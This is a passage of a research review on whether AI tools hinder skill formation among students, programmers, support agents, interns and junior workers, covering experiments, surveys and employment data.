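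Companies have started to offer guided tools that rely on leading questions, such as study mode in ChatGPT, guided learning in Google's Gemini and learning mode in Anthropic's Claude. Getting students to stay in these modes is difficult. *Designing Against Deskilling* cites research in which withholding answers discouraged weaker students and made them depend more on the system, and other research in which students got around the restrictions. The paper instead left full answers available and told people what they would give up by asking for them. This approach may suit adults better than fifteen-year-olds, whom the paper did not test.

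### Years of practice on Codeforces

All of these experiments are short, but Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Codeforces is a website where programmers practise on set problems and enter rated contests. Anyone can join, and nobody checks whether they use AI when they practise. Some users also reach the finals of two contests that ban AI, the International Collegiate Programming Contest for university teams and the International Olympiad in Informatics for school pupils.

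Yao could not see who used AI, so inferred it from how people practised. Someone who pastes a problem into a chatbot tends to submit code that works the first time, while someone who writes it alone more often submits a version that fails, fixes a line and tries again a minute later. Yao combined such signs into a score for how closely a person's practice resembled work with AI. More recent users had higher scores, but the timing of the change did not closely match the launch of either GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in 2021 or ChatGPT in 2022.

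Among users missing from the records of the two AI-free contests, those with a score one standard deviation higher gained about 18 fewer rating points after ChatGPT appeared, a difference equal to about 6% of the average gain. Among users in the records, the link was weaker and could have been chance. Among university contestants who started competing after Copilot appeared, those whose practice had shifted further towards the AI pattern did slightly better in the AI-free finals, though this result falls just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.055).

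Yao's explanation is that some programmers use AI to help them practise, while others use it instead of practising. The qualifying rounds ban AI, which keeps out most of those who don't practise. Knowing about the ban may also persuade people to practise properly, and the data can't separate these two effects. Either way, the rule would protect skill much as the ban on computers does in chess. Yao cites a study in which training with chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, with most of the gains going to weaker players.

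The study's weak point is its measure of AI use, because strong programmers and people who stick to easy problems also get things right the first time. People who practise less seriously for some other reason might both rely on AI and improve more slowly. Codeforces ratings are also relative, so they would not change if AI made everyone worse by the same amount. The loss, 6% of the usual gain, is small compared with many of the gloomy predictions. If AI use were badly harming the average user's skills, the gap between heavy and light users would probably be bigger, unless Yao's score measures AI use very badly.

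### How long anyone has followed the effects

The experiments can show what AI caused, but most of them stopped within the hour. Yao covered years but could only observe.

| Study | What the researchers assigned at random | What they only observed | Time between losing the tool and the last test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Plain chatbot, guided tutor or neither, class by class | What students asked the chatbot | Minutes |
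| Liu and colleagues | AI or no AI | Whether people wanted answers or hints | None |
| *Designing Against Deskilling* | AI, feedback and points | How many full answers people requested | Minutes |
| Wu and colleagues | Price of help, or no help | How long people thought before asking | A short break |
| Contractor and Reyes | AI or no AI | Whether students wanted explanations or text | One week |
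| Yao | Nothing | Style of practice and later ratings | People never lost the tool, and Yao followed them for up to eight years |

The experiments here that found harm measured it almost immediately, and the only one that waited a week found a benefit. The studies differ in nearly everything else, so this does not mean that harm fades and benefits last. Liu and colleagues cite another randomised trial, by André Barcaui, in which undergraduates who had done coursework with ChatGPT performed worse afterwards, and the effect lasted.

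None of the experiments gives much support to the stronger prediction that students will lose abilities they already have. They tested people who were learning something or warming up an old skill, so their results are about failing to learn a skill in the first place. Bastani and colleagues found harm of that kind in real lessons, and letting pupils copy answers from the back of a textbook would cause it too. The worry about AI tools is that they make answers available to copy in every subject.

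How much a year of this would lower a student's marks is guesswork, and estimates based on the Turkish figures vary widely. The four sessions covered about 15% of the term's maths. Suppose a student lost 5.4 marks out of 100 on that material, and the loss lasted until a final exam that covered the whole term and weighted every topic equally. The final mark would fall by 0.8. If the student practised every topic with the plain chatbot, it would fall by 5.4, or by more if the later topics built on the earlier ones. If a weekend of revision without the chatbot closed the gap, the mark would not fall at all.

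## Interns and junior staff working with AI tools

When an intern writes a briefing, her manager gets a document he needs, and she learns to find figures, choose the ones that matter and explain them. A school essay is assigned only for the learning, so a student who has a chatbot write it wastes the exercise. An intern who has a chatbot write the briefing may still do what the firm pays her for, even though she misses the practice.

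When a junior employee writes a briefing, the firm judges her mainly on the result, so she has good reason to use whatever makes it better or quicker. But routine work is also how juniors train, even if nobody planned it that way. According to *Prompt to perform?* (2026), a commentary from the Berlin research institute HIIG, managers often remark that ChatGPT now does tasks they used to give to junior staff, and juniors build the expertise they will later need to use AI well through those tasks. Trainees in robotic surgery lost practice in much the same way once senior surgeons no longer needed their help to operate.

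Supervisors read juniors' work partly to find out what they understand. If an intern adds up the wrong column, her manager can see what to explain, but not if a chatbot corrects the sum first. Interns have some protection that students lack. Somebody uses their work, so their mistakes tend to come back to them, and a colleague nearby can explain what went wrong.

### Programmers learning a new tool

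*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) comes closest to a direct test of learning at work. Shen and Tamkin paid 52 programmers $150 each to learn Trio, a package of ready-made Python code that helps a program do several things at once. All used Python at least weekly and had tried AI coding tools, but none had used Trio.

Half of the participants, chosen at random, had an AI assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o that could see their code and would write the complete, correct answer if asked. Both groups had the instructions and web search. Everyone got up to 35 minutes to write a timer that kept printing the seconds while other parts of the program ran, and to write code that fetched records and handled any that were missing. They then took a quiz without AI, with 14 questions worth 27 points, on the concepts they had just used.

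The AI group finished in about 23 minutes and the group without AI in about 25, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.39). Some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant, which used up much of the time it saved them. But everyone with AI finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, the AI group was clearly faster, partly because those without AI got stuck on Python details unrelated to Trio. Shen and Tamkin added hints about those details for the main study.

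The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. (Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research on an Anthropic fellowship.) The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Either gap is large for an hour's work, at about three-quarters of a standard deviation.

The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. People without AI had made more mistakes during the tasks, typically three compared with one for those using AI, and had to fix them themselves. Some of those mistakes came from misunderstanding Trio, so fixing them meant learning how it works. Shen and Tamkin think this explains much of the difference, though they did not test it separately.

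They also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly find or check for errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
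| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged 33%. The twelve in the last three averaged 69%, close to the 67% averaged by people who had no AI. Shen and Tamkin conclude that the last three patterns preserved learning. They may be right, but people chose their own pattern, as they did in the fraction experiments, so the last twelve may have been more capable to begin with and might have scored well above 67% without AI. The groups, of two to seven people each, are also too small to rank the patterns.

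People who typed out the assistant's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it, so they learned little from the extra minutes of typing.

Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half of each group had been coding for at least seven years. The people without AI scored higher at every level of experience, so the harm seems to depend more on whether the material is new to someone than on how long they have been coding. This would put interns at risk, because most of the material is new to them.

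The pilots also happened to show how hard it can be to work without AI. In the first, 35% of the participants told not to use AI did so anyway. In the second, which had stricter warnings, about 25% still did. Shen and Tamkin then switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

The main study lasted about an hour, covered one tool and tested people minutes later, and none of the participants needed Trio, a Python library, for their jobs. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents, which do whole tasks with little human input, to reduce learning further. That seems likely for anyone who wants to understand the code. It is still unclear how much of Trio a programmer will need to know once an agent writes the code, although somebody will still have to notice the agent's mistakes.

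### Customer-service agents who learned from suggestions

In 2025, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond reported a more encouraging result from several months in a real workplace. They studied support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered American customers by text chat on matters such as payroll and account access. During each chat, an AI system suggested replies and links to technical documents. The agents could ignore these suggestions, and on average they followed only 38% of them.

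With the AI system, agents resolved about 15% more problems an hour. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%, while the most skilled fifth did not improve. New agents who had the system from the start were resolving 2.5 chats an hour after two months, while agents without it took eight to ten months to reach that rate. Managers mostly decided who got the system first, but 22 agents picked at random in an early pilot gained about as much.

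Resolving more chats doesn't show that the agents learned anything, since someone who copies good replies will also resolve more. The economists avoided the phrase "learning curve" for this reason. They got a better test from unplanned system outages. During one in September 2020, the share of chats without suggestions rose from the usual 30–40% to almost 100%. If agents had only been following suggestions, their advantage should have disappeared during these outages.

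Agents who lost the system a month after getting it were hardly faster than they had been before they had it, but those who lost it after three months finished chats noticeably sooner than before, even without it. This lasting gain was concentrated among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the beginning, while those who often ignored them got no faster during outages.

The outage evidence has weaknesses. Outages were rare, lasted from a few minutes to a few hours, and may have coincided with unusual chats. The estimated time saving was larger during outages (15–25%) than at normal times (10–15%), which is odd if losing the system made work harder. During outages, the economists could measure only how long chats lasted, and a quick chat may leave the customer's problem unsolved. Still, the effect grew over the months, as one would expect if people were learning.

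This seems to contradict the Trio study, in which the people who relied most on AI learned least. But support agents who send suggested replies see how customers respond, many times a day. Much of their skill is knowing the right fix and how to phrase it well, which examples can teach. The programmers in the Trio study needed to learn how to work something out, and a finished answer let them skip that step. The agents also had to handle about a third of their chats without AI help, even when the system was working. Their previous training had been poor, consisting of short weekly sessions in which a manager might tell them to be quicker without saying how.

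The most skilled agents resolved slightly fewer problems and got slightly lower customer ratings once they had the system, yet like the others, they followed its suggestions more and more over time. The economists suggest that these agents may have begun to accept adequate replies instead of writing better ones, which looks like learned deference.

Shen and Tamkin describe a study by Wiles and colleagues in which consultants without technical training did data-science tasks better with AI, but the improvement disappeared when they no longer had the tool. Wiles and colleagues compared the AI to an exoskeleton, which adds strength only while someone is wearing it.

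### Learning or following

The outages worked as a test because they took the tool away from people whose earlier performance was on record. An employer can run the same test deliberately. In this invented example, three interns start equally able, and someone scores their work out of 100.

| | Without the tool, first week | With the tool, after six months | Without the tool, after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
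| Amira, who uses the tool and learns from it | 40 | 80 | 65 |
| Ben, who uses the tool and follows it | 40 | 80 | 42 |
| Chloe, who never has the tool | 40 | – | 60 |

A manager who sees only the middle column cannot tell Amira from Ben, but the last column shows the difference. Chloe's row is needed to interpret it because juniors improve with time on the job anyway. Amira's rise of 25 points is only 5 more than she might have managed without the tool. Ben is 18 points behind where ordinary practice would have taken him, although he has not got worse at anything. This is non-acquisition, and a test without the first week's score would miss it if Ben had started out stronger than the others.

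A real comparison would need many interns in each group, chosen at random, because individuals vary. It should also give them a little time to get used to working without the tool, so that unfamiliar conditions aren't mistaken for missing skill, and then test them again some weeks later.

Supervisors learn less from quicker checks, such as asking an intern to explain a choice or to change one part of the work on the spot. In *Humans in the Loop*, a report on three years of MIT research with more than fifty companies, Armstrong and Shah (2026) suggest that employers slip in random errors and reward people who catch them. This mostly tests for complacency, since an intern might spot a wrong total and still be unable to build the spreadsheet.

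### Mentors who can no longer read the work

Some supervisors have already had to invent such checks. Google Summer of Code, which resembles a remote internship, pays newcomers to work with volunteer mentors on open-source software, whose code anyone may read and change. Some newcomers later return as mentors. For *Mentorship, Interrupted*, Xing, Feng and colleagues (2026) went through the mentors' private mailing list from November 2022 to March 2026 and found 15 threads on AI, with 194 replies from mentors at 25 organisations. They then interviewed 15 mentors and administrators.

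Mentors found that they could now learn much less about contributors from a good proposal or working code. One received proposals that still contained the chatbot's opening line. Another chose an applicant whose proposal looked right and later found that the person couldn't use Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. Asking questions didn't always help. When one mentor asked contributors why they had made a change, they sent back an AI-generated answer. One newcomer told a mentor not to expect more code until the newcomer's AI allowance renewed.

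Mentors started checking more and teaching less. They interviewed applicants, watched them write code over a shared screen, and enforced their organisations' rules on AI. One described getting 5,000-line submissions that the contributor expected them to review within two days. Another estimated that reviews took 20–30% longer when the contributor had disclosed AI use, because of the extra tests. One organisation left the programme because it could not keep up.

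This burden depended partly on the rule an organisation chose. If newcomers were barred from using AI for certain work, mentors had to work out who or what had written it, which they described as close to impossible. If newcomers were required to understand what they submitted, mentors could ask them to explain it. That conversation also taught the newcomer something, so checking didn't take time away from teaching.

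Mentors used AI themselves to prepare introductory material, summarise submissions and give newcomers quick feedback on simple errors. One new mentor doubted they could have managed the time without it.

The study shows how mentors see the problem. Xing and colleagues did not interview newcomers or test anyone's skills, so they can't say whether this year's newcomers learned less than earlier ones. People with complaints are also more likely to write to a mailing list, and three of the six co-authors work at Google, which runs the programme. But a mentor who can't tell whether a newcomer understands the code has a problem even if the newcomer does understand it.

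*Shaping Early-Career Success in the Age of AI* (KPMG, 2026) describes the same problem in a field study of 523 early-career staff at the accounting and consulting firm. KPMG and the University of Texas at Austin first had AI agents do a piece of client-style work alone, then had staff do it with the same AI. Half of the staff (50.1%) beat the AI's solo result. About a quarter (25.8%) roughly matched it, mostly by accepting what the AI produced. The remaining 24.1% did worse than the AI alone.

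People who did worse than the AI scored as well on basic professional skills as those who beat it, but they often criticised the wrong things in the AI's work. Those who matched the AI had the lowest skills of the three groups. A manager who graded only the finished work would have rated this least skilled group above a more skilled one. KPMG, which sells advice on the subject, takes this as a reason to train people to direct AI better. The study measured what people produced with AI at one point in time, so it doesn't show whether they were getting better or worse at their jobs.

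### What interns say, and what apprentices may show

*AI in Work-Based Learning* (Miranda, Manalese and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 384 student interns in the Philippines, conducted between May and July 2025. Most worked in offices or schools. They used AI most often to find examples, correct grammar and understand instructions, and least often to write reports. Every task averaged below 3 on a five-point scale from "never" to "very often".

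Interns tended to agree that AI helped them finish tasks faster and more accurately (3.76 out of 5) and that their supervisors didn't stop them from using it (3.60). They agreed less strongly that they avoided it when a task called for independent effort (3.14, just above the midpoint), though these are the tasks where they stand to lose the most practice.

Some of the figures in Miranda and colleagues' survey of 384 interns are inconsistent. They report that 48% used ChatGPT, but the 296 people behind that figure are 77% of the sample, so the 48% is probably a share of all the tools that people named. The survey was meant to include only users of AI tools, but 132 interns said they had used none during their placement. Since 296 and 132 add up to more than 384, at least 44 people must have said both that they used ChatGPT and that they used no AI tools. Miranda and colleagues write that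 AI sometimes limited skill development, but they support this with other people's research, because their own survey did not measure skill.

A German trial could provide better evidence on trainees. *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, by Brosch, Langer and colleagues, describes an experiment with final-year IT apprentices, who split their time between a firm and a vocational school. Under the plan in *New Technologies and Productivity* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), 800 apprentices would draw lots to decide which half got ChatGPT and which half worked on computers without internet access. All would first do a ten-minute task alone, then three longer tasks, two of them beyond the normal level of their training. They would answer questions after each task to show what they had understood.

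Neither the registry entry nor the project's Stanford page gives results yet, and *The Future of Apprenticeships*, the project record from Germany's vocational training institute, BIBB, lists the work as running until the end of 2026. The trial is much larger than Shen and Tamkin's, and its first task gives each person a starting score. But it doesn't end with a task that everyone does alone, so it will be better evidence of how well apprentices understood their AI-assisted work than of whether they could have done it without AI. The comparison group has no web search either, so any difference between the groups will also include the effect of losing ordinary reference material.

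### Fewer junior jobs

Juniors who use AI badly at work can still learn from colleagues, but people who aren't hired get neither the practice nor the colleagues. A fall in junior hiring could therefore keep more people from acquiring skills than AI use at work does. Evidence of such a fall, however, doesn't show whether the juniors who are hired learn less.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used American payroll records covering millions of workers up to June 2026. They found no sign that AI had displaced workers across the whole economy. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of people the same age in less exposed jobs. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and the gap for young people had widened since the first version of the study in August 2025.

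The 19% gap compares exposed jobs with less exposed ones, so it does not mean that one in five junior jobs has gone. If employment in the less exposed jobs had grown by 10%, for example, a 19% gap would mean employment in the exposed jobs had fallen by about 11%. Job advertisements show a similar split between junior and senior work. According to *The Capability Transfer* (2026), which cites the job site Indeed, American entry-level postings fell by 7.5% in the year to May 2026, while senior ones rose by 14.7%. People with at least ten years' experience sent 30% of the applications for entry-level jobs.

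Researchers disagree about how much of this is due to AI. Chandar (2026), in *AI and Labor Market Trends*, a set of slides on the payroll data, calls the findings "Correlations, not causal". Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the same pattern in public statistics and compared it with earlier downturns. They measured how far young people's employment in exposed work had fallen relative to other work and to older people.

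| Period | Relative fall in young people's employment in exposed industries |
|---|---|
| 2001 recession and aftermath | About 15% |
| 2008–09 recession and aftermath | About 18% |
| 2022 to late 2025 | About 16% |

The same industries cut young workers about as heavily in two recessions that had nothing to do with chatbots, so the recent fall may partly be what happens to new entrants whenever employers in these industries become cautious. In those recessions, older workers in the exposed industries lost jobs too. This time their numbers seem to have held up, as one would expect if AI were replacing juniors in particular, but that estimate is imprecise. In a second public dataset, the fall among young workers was about 12% by one method and only 2% by another, and the 2% could be due to chance. Meng and Chen conclude that the data fit weaker access to these jobs for the youngest workers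 but cannot show that AI is responsible.

The evidence that AI reduces junior employment is mixed. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites work by Lambert and Schindler in which the apparent effect of AI becomes much weaker in some settings once they account for remote working. It also cites Ando and colleagues, who found that job postings in 110 economies fell in occupations more exposed to AI, but not significantly more for juniors than for seniors. Meng and Chen mention a Danish study in which firms that adopted AI did not cut early-career jobs more than others, and an American one in which adopting GitHub Copilot was associated with hiring more junior software engineers. *The Capability Transfer* reports that the European Central Bank and the OECD attribute most of the weakness in youth employment to a cooling economy and a mismatch of skills.

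*Automation in the Wake of GenAI* (Gschwendt and Schilter, 2026) tests more directly whether expected automation leads employers to cut training places, though it measures their plans rather than actual cuts. In the experiment, recruiters at more than 2,800 Swiss firms read descriptions of how far AI might automate an occupation and reported their plans for training places. They planned to cut more places when they expected AI to take over more of the tasks.

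Less than a third of the average planned cut in training came from firms that would still need trained specialists but would train fewer of them. The rest came from firms that expected to need fewer people in the occupation. The first kind of cut is more worrying for skills because it leaves the trade short of experts later. Gschwendt and Schilter found that it made up a substantially larger share where automation was intensive. These are intentions that recruiters stated in a questionnaire, and firms may act differently when they have to find someone to do the work.

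### What employers believe

Many managers are convinced that juniors who use AI are missing something. *Entry-level roles and AI* (Human Resources Director, 2026) reports a discussion among senior personnel managers. One of them, Sarah Novelli of the facilities company BGIS, recalls learning employment law by looking things up. She can tell when ChatGPT gives her a wrong answer, but she doubts that new staff can. Another participant wanted juniors back in the office so they could learn by listening to colleagues.

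Novelli may well be right about herself, but nobody tested her junior staff, and experienced people have often thought that beginners had it too easy. Surveys of workers have a similar limit. *Gen Z is learning with AI more than anyone* (Sataua, 2026) reports that 57% of the youngest workers in a survey of more than 5,000 people struggled to apply what they had learned, compared with 40% of people in Generation X. The survey covered every way of learning, so the results don't show whether AI played any part. Preply, which ran the survey, sells lessons with human tutors.

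### Why workplace data miss learning

Firms collect a great deal of data about AI, such as how often staff use it, how many tasks they finish and how long each one takes. These data cover the use of skill, whether the person's or the AI's, but hardly any show whether a person is becoming more skilled. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, calls this the "stock–formation gap", where the stock is the expertise people already have and formation is how new people acquire it.

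AI companies' data have the same gap on a larger scale. Fan cites an Anthropic dataset of over four million conversations, in which about 57% of use looked like people working with the AI and 43% like people handing work over to it. Those conversations come mainly from skilled professionals, who have less to learn. Labeling how someone worked with AI also doesn't show what they could do afterwards. In the Trio study, people who repeatedly used the assistant to find errors sent more messages than most and had the lowest quiz scores. A firm that counted messages would have mistaken them for keen learners.

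Experiments measure what people can do alone, but with far fewer people and for much shorter periods. Fan therefore concludes that the evidence doesn't support claims about whole populations in either direction. Fan proposes linking consenting users' records of AI use to tests they take without AI, before and after, and randomly varying whether the AI gives them answers, hints, feedback or an evaluation of their own attempts.

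Having AI coach people while they do the task themselves may be the option that matters most at work. Fan describes a trial by Kumar and colleagues in which 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by nearly one standard deviation on most measures. Most interns use chatbots the other way round, supervising while the AI does the task.

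Employers have little reason to run such tests themselves. A test takes staff away from paid work, and a firm that finds a problem has to pay to fix it. Staff may also worry that a low score will count against them. If an intern leaves after ten weeks, the firm would bear the whole cost of the test and her next employer would get most of the benefit.
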